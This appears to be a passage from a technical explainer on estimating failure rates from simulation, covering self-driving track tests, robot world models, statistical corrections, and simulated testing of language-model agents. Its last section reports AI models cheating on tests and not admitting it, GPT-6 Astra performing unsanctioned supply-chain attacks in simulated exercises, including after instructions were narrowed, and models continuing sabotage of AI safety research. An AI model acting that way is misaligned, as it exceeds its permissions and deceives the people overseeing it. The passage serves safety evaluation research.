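Fresh runs at the selected setting correct for random noise but not for errors in the simulator, which recur in every run. To find those errors, the tester needs evidence from outside the simulator, ideally from a real trial. A second simulator with different physics is a cheaper way to expose some of them, but it will miss any caused by a simplification that both simulators share.

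### From simulation to a test track

Fremont and colleagues re-ran simulated failures at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, and built a detailed digital copy of the streets from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian starts walking, how far the pedestrian gets before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

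About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven settings and ran them on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Settings | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Three of the eight runs at settings that failed in simulation were safe, a false-alarm rate of 38%. One of the 15 runs at settings that passed was unsafe, a miss rate of 7%. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% intervals are about 9% to 76% for the false-alarm rate and 0.2% to 32% for the miss rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only seven settings.

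The false-alarm rate may also understate the simulator's accuracy. Each of the two failing settings produced at least two unsafe track runs out of four, and in one of those unsafe runs the car hit the dummy. A setting with a real risk of around 60% will often pass a single run. The simulator correctly classified both settings as dangerous, even though it couldn't predict the outcome of every run.

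Missed failures can matter more than false alarms because so many settings pass in simulation. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 simulated runs, 1.3% of real runs would be unsafe ones at settings that failed in simulation (0.02 × 5/8), and 6.5%, five times as many, would be unsafe ones at settings that passed (0.98 × 1/15). The 6.5% is probably too high, since two thirds of the track runs at passing settings were deliberately close to the failure region. Still, a developer who follows up only on simulated failures could miss most of the real ones.

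In the missed failure, the vehicle came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In another setting, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because the platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment and someone had to trigger it by hand when a timer ran out.

To separate this problem from errors in the simulator, the team took four track runs, recovered the pedestrian's actual timing from the recordings and simulated each run five more times with that timing. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in position or timing. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds on average, while repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4. A bound on this distance would let a tester transfer a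 simulated safety guarantee to the real car. But in simulation, even the safest of the seven settings cleared the safety limit by only 3.45 metres, less than the smallest average difference between real and simulated paths. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

The track tests took eight people half a day to set up and another half day for around 25 runs. This helps explain the small sample and why it makes sense to use a simulator to choose what to test.

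### Robots in generated video

Recent studies of robots replace the physics program with a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The program under test, called a policy, receives the generated images and chooses the next movement, and the process repeats.

The largest such comparison is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025). The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to produce matching views from four cameras around a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy, both in generated video and on real robots, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting a chocolate-brown bar into a lunch bag. Including further tests in altered scenes, the team ran over 1,600 real trials. People watched the eight-second videos and judged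 whether the robot had succeeded.

The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted success rates that were too low. The real and simulated trials used the same scenes, so the model must have produced more false alarms than missed failures.

The team also looked for dangerous behaviour by using an image generator to add hazards to photographs of a tabletop, then running the policy in the resulting simulated scenes. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The paper doesn't report how many scenes they tried to repeat or how many attempts failed to reproduce the behaviour, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It does show one possible source of false alarms, which is that in some videos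 a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else.

Other world models make tasks too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four types of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each task. Simulated and real performance were strongly correlated, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same bias in both world models it tested, though with only five real trials per task and policy. Overstating success is the more dangerous bias in a safety test, because the simulator misses more real failures than it produces false ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a world model will overstate risk, or apply a correction measured on one world model to another. A tester can estimate the bias for a particular model and simulator from a few matched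 real trials, as the next section explains.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

Many of these studies report how well a simulator ranks policies rather than how accurately it predicts their risk. A common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. If every simulated failure rate were exactly twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1.

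Another measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, and is zero when the simulator's ranking is correct.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.033. The correlation is 0.91. Both figures look good, but every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low. For the best policy, the simulator predicts a failure rate of 50% when the real rate is 20%.

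A developer choosing which version to improve only needs to know how the versions rank. But an assessor who must decide whether a robot fails less than 1% of the time needs to know the risk itself, which a high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't establish.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports some of the highest correlations between simulated and real results. It recreated in simulation the tests behind RoboArena, a ranking of robot policies based on real trials, and compared the results for eight policies. The Pearson correlation was 0.989, and the rank correlation was 0.970. The comparison took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, with the language model GPT-4o judging the videos. Correlation improved when the tests covered more varied scenes and tasks.

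But simulators can also rank policies wrongly. *PolaRiS* (2025), which presents a method for recreating real scenes in simulation, also tested an open-source video model called Ctrl-World. The model's videos often contained made-up details when the robot touched an object, which made them hard to score, and its policy rankings were wrong, with an MMRV of 0.22. The paper also examined Libero, an established simulated benchmark. Nearly all the policies succeeded on it 90% to 95% of the time, yet their real performance ranged from very poor to very good, so Libero scores alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the good ones.

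Ranking policies correctly on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee ranking them correctly in unusual conditions. The Gemini Robotics Team tested this by changing the background, adding soft toys or asking the robot to handle an unfamiliar object, then recreating the edited scenes with real items. For their best policy, the simulator ranked the changes by difficulty fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. Unfamiliar objects reduced success the most. All the policies did badly with them, so it was harder to tell which was best.

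### Scenes that no car has recorded

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a world model that generates camera images and lidar data for Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge collection of videos. Engineers can change the route of a recorded drive, move other road users or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

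This reduces the number of real situations that have no simulated counterpart, which improving accuracy on familiar scenes cannot do. But the new scenes are hard to check. Waymo can regenerate a drive that its cars recorded and compare the two, but a good match is little evidence that the simulator correctly predicts how an elephant will look to the lidar or which way it will move. Waymo claims the highest realism for simulations made from actual footage. Its announcement contains no figures comparing the car's simulated and real behaviour, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

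For now, the generated scenes are best treated as a source of possible failures to investigate. They may well be very useful for that, but a failure rate measured over them would depend on how accurate they are, which nobody outside the company can judge.

### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies one of the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a parallel text on vehicle approval, UN Regulation No. 185.

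The proposed global regulation accepts simulation as one of several kinds of evidence. It requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case and monitoring after the vehicles are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and software connected to it) and identify its limitations. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the rules for the tests that assessors use to confirm a manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs summarises it as allowing virtual tests that stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. This fits the mathematics,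 because a simulated result can support a claim only about situations that the simulator can represent, and only if someone has checked how accurately it represents them.

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must provide documents demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance on these rules with an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, where a human remains responsible, also has an annex on this subject, listed on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

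The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation relies on the manufacturer's safety processes and evidence rather than explicit performance figures. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is accurate enough for each claim, and the methods for making that argument are still immature. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) worked through an example of formally comparing simulated and real test results, which they describe as only a first step towards statistically defensible safety claims.

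## How can a few real trials correct a simulated mean?

Some world models make a robot's tasks too hard and others too easy, so a simulated failure rate may be too high or too low. A tester can measure the error on a few real trials and correct the simulated rate by that amount. Prediction-powered inference does this and gives the corrected rate a margin of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots, treating each simulated run as a prediction of a real one.

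### The correction step by step

1. Draw n real situations at random from the deployment distribution, run the model in each and record the losses y₁, …, yₙ.
2. Recreate the same n situations in the simulator and record the simulated losses s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Average the differences yᵢ − sᵢ. This average is the correction.
4. Draw N further situations from the same distribution, run them only in the simulator and record the losses s′₁, …, s′_N.
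5. Add the correction to the mean of these further losses.

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)$$

Suppose a robot fails in 12 of 50 real trials and in 9 of the 50 matching simulations. The correction is 3/50, or 6 percentage points. If the robot fails in 17% of 5,000 further simulated runs, the corrected failure rate is 23%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. The two sets of simulated runs come from the same distribution, so they have the same expected loss, and it cancels:

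$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]=\mathbb{E}[s']+\mathbb{E}[y]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[y].$$

In the extreme case, a broken simulator reports a failure every time. The mean of the further runs is then 100%, and the correction is the failure rate in the real trials minus 100%, so their sum is the failure rate in the real trials.

The cancellation requires the real situations to be a random sample from deployment. Suppose half of a robot's work is at night, and the simulator is accurate by day but understates the failure rate by 20 points at night. A team that runs its real trials only by day will calculate a correction of zero, and its estimate will be 10 points too low. Fremont and colleagues chose their seven track settings by hand, so those settings couldn't supply a correction for their whole scenario. The team must also stop changing the simulator before it runs the paired trials. If it tunes the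 simulator to match those 50 results, the differences between simulated and real results will be smaller in those trials than in other situations.

### How many real trials it saves

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error, the paired differences and the further simulated runs. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-s)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{N}} .$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 20% and the tester can afford 50 real trials. On their own, these give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 0.057. Now suppose an unbiased simulator disagrees with reality in 10% of cases, half of them false alarms and half missed failures. The difference y − s is then +1 in 5% of cases, −1 in another 5% and zero otherwise, so its variance is 0.10. With 5,000 further runs, the standard error is

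$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{50}+\frac{0.16}{5000}}=0.045 .$$

About 79 real trials would give the same precision without a simulator. Unlimited simulation would raise this figure only to 80, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

The correction stops improving precision once the differences vary as much as the real losses do. For an unbiased simulator and a large N, the break-even disagreement rate is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. At p = 20%, this is 16%. If the simulator disagrees more often than that, the corrected estimate is still unbiased but less precise than an estimate from the 50 real trials alone.

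Errors in one direction add less variance to the corrected estimate than errors in both directions. If the simulator disagrees with the real trials 10% of the time and every disagreement is a false alarm, the variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. This is slightly less than for the unbiased simulator because the correction removes the average error.

At a failure rate of 1%, the break-even disagreement rate is also about 1%. To be useful, an unbiased simulator must reproduce just over half of the real failures in the same situations where they occur. Even if it reproduces 90% of them, the standard error after 50 real trials is 0.65 percentage points, or 65% of the failure rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% would still take about 2,000 real trials with this simulator, compared with 9,900 without one.

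The margin of error can also be misleading when failures are rare. With that good simulator, all 50 pairs will agree in about 90% of tests. The correction and its estimated standard error are then both zero, as if the simulator were perfect. But by the rule of three, we can conclude from 50 agreements only that the disagreement rate is probably below 6%.

Randomness also causes disagreement. If every setting has the 20% risk from the earlier car example, even a perfect simulator disagrees with reality in 32% of cases, and the standard error is 0.080, much larger than 0.057. The tester can avoid this loss of precision by simulating each paired situation many times and using the average as sᵢ.

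### Giving the simulator less weight

Control variates are an older statistical technique that multiplies the simulated losses by a weight β:

$$\hat\mu_\beta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta s_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s'_j .$$

With β = 1, this is the correction described above. With β = 0, it is the mean of the real trials. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, so the tester can choose the one that gives the smallest variance. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive it for a simulator whose own mean is known only from a sample:

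$$\beta=\frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)},\qquad
\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_\beta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

Here, ρ is the correlation between simulated and real losses, not a setting. If ρ is zero, the best weight is zero and the simulator doesn't affect the estimate. The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so with the best weight the estimate is at least as precise as one from the real trials alone.

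The table shows the results of both methods for the 20% example, with 50 real trials and 5,000 further simulated runs. The figures in brackets show how many real trials alone would give the same precision.

| Disagreement | Correlation | Standard error with β = 1 | Standard error with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.021 (370) | 0.020 (385) |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.045 (79) | 0.041 (94) |
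| 16% | 0.50 | 0.057 (50) | 0.049 (66) |
| 32% | 0 | 0.080 (25) | 0.057 (50) |

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds the same kind of weight to prediction-powered inference, because the original intervals could be wider than those from real data alone. The tester has to estimate the best weight from the paired trials, so the weight reliably prevents this only when there are enough of them.

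### Results from cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on recorded drives. Their simulator reconstructed each drive from its sensor logs, which made it straightforward to pair real and simulated runs. For intersections, they estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 pairs and 781 further simulated runs. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and control variates reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. This is close to the best possible result of 919, which would require a perfect simulator whose runs were as informative as real drives.

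The study's case is also an easy one, because every drive has a closest distance and a simulator that starts from a drive's recording should get it roughly right. Predicting which drives end in a crash is much harder, and the study didn't attempt it.

The simulator barely improved the estimate for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials, simulated each trial, and added 400 more simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small neural network on some of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. One version, trained on 50 pairs, raised the correlation to 0.62. A version trained on 40 pairs gave the lowest variance, 6% below that of the real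 trials alone.

Luo and colleagues say it would take 38% more real tests to match this improvement without simulation. That figure seems to compare 200 real trials with the 145 pairs their formula requires at a correlation of 0.62, leaving out the 50 pairs used for training. Including them brings the total to 195, which saves only 5 real trials. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to about 13 extra real trials.

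### SureSim

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, which applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms that pick up objects. They tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by refining random noise. They trained it on 200 demonstrations of putting a toy tomato on a plate. The other was π₀, a general robot model, which they fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box.

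For each real object, an off-the-shelf tool built a three-dimensional model from a single photograph. The team scaled the model to the object's real size and placed it in a simulated copy of the workspace. To reduce chance differences between real and simulated results, they gave the policy the same random seed in both settings. They also ran each simulated trial from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position, then averaged the scores. Each real attempt was scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

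Each analysis used 60 pairs, and the team repeated it on 100 random selections from their data. The additional simulations used objects from an existing library, up to 700 for the diffusion policy and about 2,100 for π₀.

| Test | Mean real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.70 | over 25% |
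| π₀, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | −0.05 | none |

In the last test, the team left out the hardest starting position. The robot then succeeded almost every time, which left very little variation for the simulator to predict, and the differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. The simulator and the policy were the same as in the test with four positions, where simulation did help. A simulator that saves real trials on one task therefore may not save them on another. Before running thousands of simulations, a tester can use a small pilot to check whether the differences vary less than the real scores.

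The savings in real trials are smaller than the variances imply. For the diffusion policy, halving the variance should save almost half of the real trials, but the average width of a 90% interval fell only from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim's more cautious intervals probably account for most of the difference. They are valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have fixed limits, whereas the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the sample is large enough for its average to follow a normal curve.

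Badithela and colleagues criticise the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues because, with few pairs, the estimated variance can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. In tests on artificial data with a known mean, those intervals missed the mean more often than they should have at the lower confidence levels, and the problem grew with more simulated runs. SureSim's intervals met their stated confidence throughout. Its wider intervals seem preferable for a safety claim that relies on a few dozen trials.

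One weakness of SureSim is that its proof requires the extra objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No large collection of real objects with matching three-dimensional models exists, so the team had to assume that the library was similar enough. In the test with four positions, π₀ had a mean score of 0.825 in the real trials, 0.820 in simulation on models of the real objects, and 0.772 in simulation on the library, which gives a corrected score of about 0.78. The difference between the corrected and real scores could be chance, but if the library objects are harder, the correction doesn't remove the resulting bias and the interval doesn't allow for it.

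### Intervals that allow early stopping

A team that pays for every real trial will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With ordinary confidence intervals, checking after each trial and stopping at a favourable result raises the error rate, because every check is another chance to be wrong. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) construct intervals that stay valid no matter when the team stops.

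The tester bets against every possible value of the mean. For a candidate value m, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and chooses a bet λ before each real trial. A loss of y multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − m). If m is the true mean, this factor averages 1 whatever the bet, so the game is fair. The wealth in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). The tester rejects m if the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

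The simulators only set the size and direction of the bets. If they predict a mean loss of μ̂ with variance v, the bet against m is

$$\lambda=\frac{\hat\mu-m}{v+(\hat\mu-m)^2} .$$

Suppose the simulators predict a failure rate of 20%, with a variance of 0.16, and the tester wants to rule out a rate of 50%. The bet is −0.3/0.25 = −1.2. Each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. Seven passes in a row bring the wealth to 27, which rules out 50%. If the true rate is 20%, ruling out 50% typically takes about 16 trials.

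If the simulators wrongly predicted 80%, the tester would bet in the other direction and lose wealth on every pass. The interval would stay wide but keep its coverage, because the game against the true mean is fair for any bet chosen in advance. Chen and Weng also use several simulators and give more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far.

This approach needs only a predicted mean and variance from each simulator, not paired situations. But the real trials must be independent draws from the deployment distribution. Chen and Weng prove the coverage and give synthetic examples, so it is still unclear how many trials the method would save on a real robot.

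### A check against 300 real trials

A corrected estimate is hard to check because the true mean is usually unknown. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, which presents a robot evaluation framework called MetaFine, ran 300 real trials per policy to obtain a reference. The task was to grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They also collected three separate sets of 20 paired trials for each policy and ran 1,000 further simulations. These are the estimated success rates:

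| Policy | Real trials only, three sets | Corrected, three sets | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates vary much less from set to set. For π₀.₅, a newer version of π₀, the correction reduces the standard deviation from 11.5 points to 2.6 and the largest error from 10 points to 6. For π₀, it reduces the standard deviation from 5.8 points to 2.9 and the largest error from 5.3 to 3.3. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes small real tests more stable.

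The paired results give reason to doubt this. Simulated and real outcomes differed in 19 of 60 pairs (32%) for π₀.₅ and 15 of 60 (25%) for π₀, above the break-even rates of about 23% and 24% at these success rates. With 20 pairs, the corrected estimates should therefore have standard errors of about 12.5 and 11.3 points, slightly worse than the 10.7 and 10.9 for real trials alone. Three sets per policy are too few to measure a spread reliably, so the small spread may be partly luck.

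Combining the three sets also removes the advantage. The 60 real trials give 68.3% for π₀.₅ and 61.7% for π₀. The corrected estimates are 69.0% and 58.7%, each slightly further from the reference than the real-trial figure. A more convincing check would divide the 300 reference trials into 15 sets of 20, simulate the same situations and compare the spread over all 15.

### Why the correction doesn't reach the worst case

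These methods all estimate a mean, and none bounds the worst-case risk. Suppose again that the model always fails in a situation that makes up 0.1% of real use, and that the simulator predicts no failures there but is right everywhere else. If each test uses 50 random real trials, about 95% of tests will miss that situation and give a correction of zero. Nearly all the others will hit it once and give a correction of 2 percentage points. The correction is right on average, as the proof shows, but most testers will see no sign that the real worst-case risk is 100%.

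Adding the average correction to the simulated maximum doesn't help, because the simulator's error at its worst setting can be very different from its average error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on the mean may miss safety-critical problems and leave measures of extreme losses to future work. The original version of prediction-powered inference can also estimate quantiles, such as the loss that the model exceeds in 5% of situations, but a quantile doesn't show how bad the losses beyond it are.

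A tester can estimate the mean separately for each group of situations, such as night driving or intersections, which may reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the overall mean. Each group then needs its own random sample of real trials. To check the worst setting a search has found, the tester has to run real trials at that setting. Those trials can give a lower bound on the real worst-case risk, but the random sample used to correct the mean can't simply include them, because the tester chose them for being dangerous.

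## How is simulated risk estimated for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Its environment is mostly text, including instructions, files, messages and output from other programs, so testers often use another language model as the simulator.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an office agent deletes files that its user wants to keep. The setting ρ consists of the task, the tool descriptions and the instructions for a simulated user. When the agent issues a command to list a folder, the simulating model generates a plausible list of files. It continues in this way until the episode ends, and each episode is one run. Another language model, the judge, then scores the transcript. This score is the loss, for example 1 if the agent deleted a protected file and 0 otherwise.

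Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs at the same setting can end differently. Estimating r(ρ) therefore takes repeated runs. The rule of three and the standard errors work as they do for cars. Importance sampling is harder because its weights require the probability of each setting in deployment, and nobody can write down the probability of a particular paragraph of instructions. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two tasks, so it's unclear what a grid of settings or a limit on how fast risk changes would mean.

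### Implausible worlds and mistaken judges

A model that simulates an agent's environment can produce inconsistent or unrealistic details. It may list a file in one reply and report in the next that the file doesn't exist, or give the agent a password that no real company would leave in the open. The agent's failures in such a simulation may not occur in real use. Conventional simulators of computer networks have faults too. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error in one hacking test started the models further inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended. The models completed every uninterrupted run, but the error had made the test easier.

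The judge adds errors of its own. If the true failure rate is p, and the judge flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the harmless runs, the share of runs it flags is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the judge flags 2.9% of runs, and about two thirds of those are harmless. The tester can recover the 1% with the formula on the right, but only if they know f precisely. If they believe f is 1%, they will estimate a failure rate of 2.1% from the same flags. People can measure the judge's error rates by rereading a random sample of transcripts. Prediction-powered inference also works, with the judge's verdicts as the predictions and the human verdicts as the truth. This corrects the judge's average error but not the error from implausible simulated worlds, because the people are reading the same simulated transcripts.

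Judges can also be wrong when the agent cheats. A judge that checks only whether the agent reached its goal would count a successful cheat as a pass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% of tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

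### ToolEmu, Petri and Bloom

The best-known early simulator of this kind is ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. One language model simulated 36 tools across 144 test cases, and another judged the agent's behaviour. Human reviewers checked the failures and concluded that 68.8% of them would also be failures in reality. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases according to the automatic judge. The researchers had picked the cases for their high stakes, so this rate doesn't predict how often the agent would fail in ordinary work. ToolEmu also had an adversarial mode, closer to falsification, in which the simulating model steered events towards a failure.

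Petri, released by Anthropic in October 2025, automates more of the work. The tester describes a suspicion in words. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the users and the tools, and talks to the model under test over many turns. A judge scores the transcript. Petri is mainly a search tool, because the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. If 30% of its transcripts contain deception, that percentage depends on the auditor's skill as well as the model's behaviour, as with any adaptive search.

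Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the simulations more realistic. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. Mitchell reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) that this version separates the auditor from the model under test, so researchers can adjust each without changing the other. This should make it easier to compare several models under the same auditor.

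Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 to measure how often and how severely a behaviour occurs. The tester specifies one behaviour, such as flattering a deluded user, and Bloom generates many scenarios meant to bring it out. A judge scores the behaviour in each run, and Bloom reports the share of runs that score 7 or more out of 10. The generated scenarios are the test distribution for this rate, so a different generating model could produce a different rate for the same agent.

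### A simulated rate for GPT-6 Astra

Petri can also produce a rate if the tester fixes the scenario and counts outcomes over repeated runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The model was told to complete a cybersecurity exercise, and AISI counted how often it went outside the exercise to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Language models simulated every tool and reply. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

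Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The two percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as 6%.

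The simulation's automatic replies may have raised Astra's attack rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A real supervisor might well have refused. But in some of these cases Astra's reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic, so the reply is a poor excuse for the attacks. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems.

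OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

Both results can be right, because AISI built its scenarios around earlier incidents in which agents had attacked outside systems, while OpenAI's comparison covers its alignment tests as a whole. Astra could well be safer on most tasks and more dangerous in a hacking exercise. A company that uses Astra for security testing should give the 29.2% more weight than OpenAI's overall comparison, though the figure doesn't measure the model's risk in general.

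AISI also ran simulations in which sabotage of AI safety research was already under way and measured how often models actively continued it. The rates were 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. These probabilities are conditional on sabotage having started. If a model started sabotage in one task out of 1,000 and continued it 7% of the time, the probability of both would be 7 in 100,000. Multilevel splitting multiplies probabilities in the same way, but here the tester wrote the starting point, and the model might never reach it by itself.

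### Forecasting the riskiest query at deployment scale

A test with 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million task that users will eventually bring. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst tasks in a small test to try to predict how bad that rare task will be. They study single queries instead of long agent episodes. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour, so it corresponds to r(ρ) with a pass-or-fail loss.

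An answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but the elicitation probability is a graded score. A query that draws a refusal almost every time may still have a chance of one in 10,000 of drawing a harmful answer, and this makes it more informative than a query with a chance of one in a billion. The forecast uses these small differences:

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in deployment and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
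2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment with n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
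5. Convert that score back to a probability Q(n), the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

Combining the last two steps gives a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)=K\,n^{-c},\qquad c=-\frac{1}{a},\quad K=e^{b/a}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the fitted line passes through both. From the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two thirds. The power law repeats this factor with each tenfold increase in n. For 10,000 queries the exponent falls to 2.67, a probability of about 1 in 460. For 100,000 it falls to 1.78, so the tester would expect the worst query in a deployment of that size to fail about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

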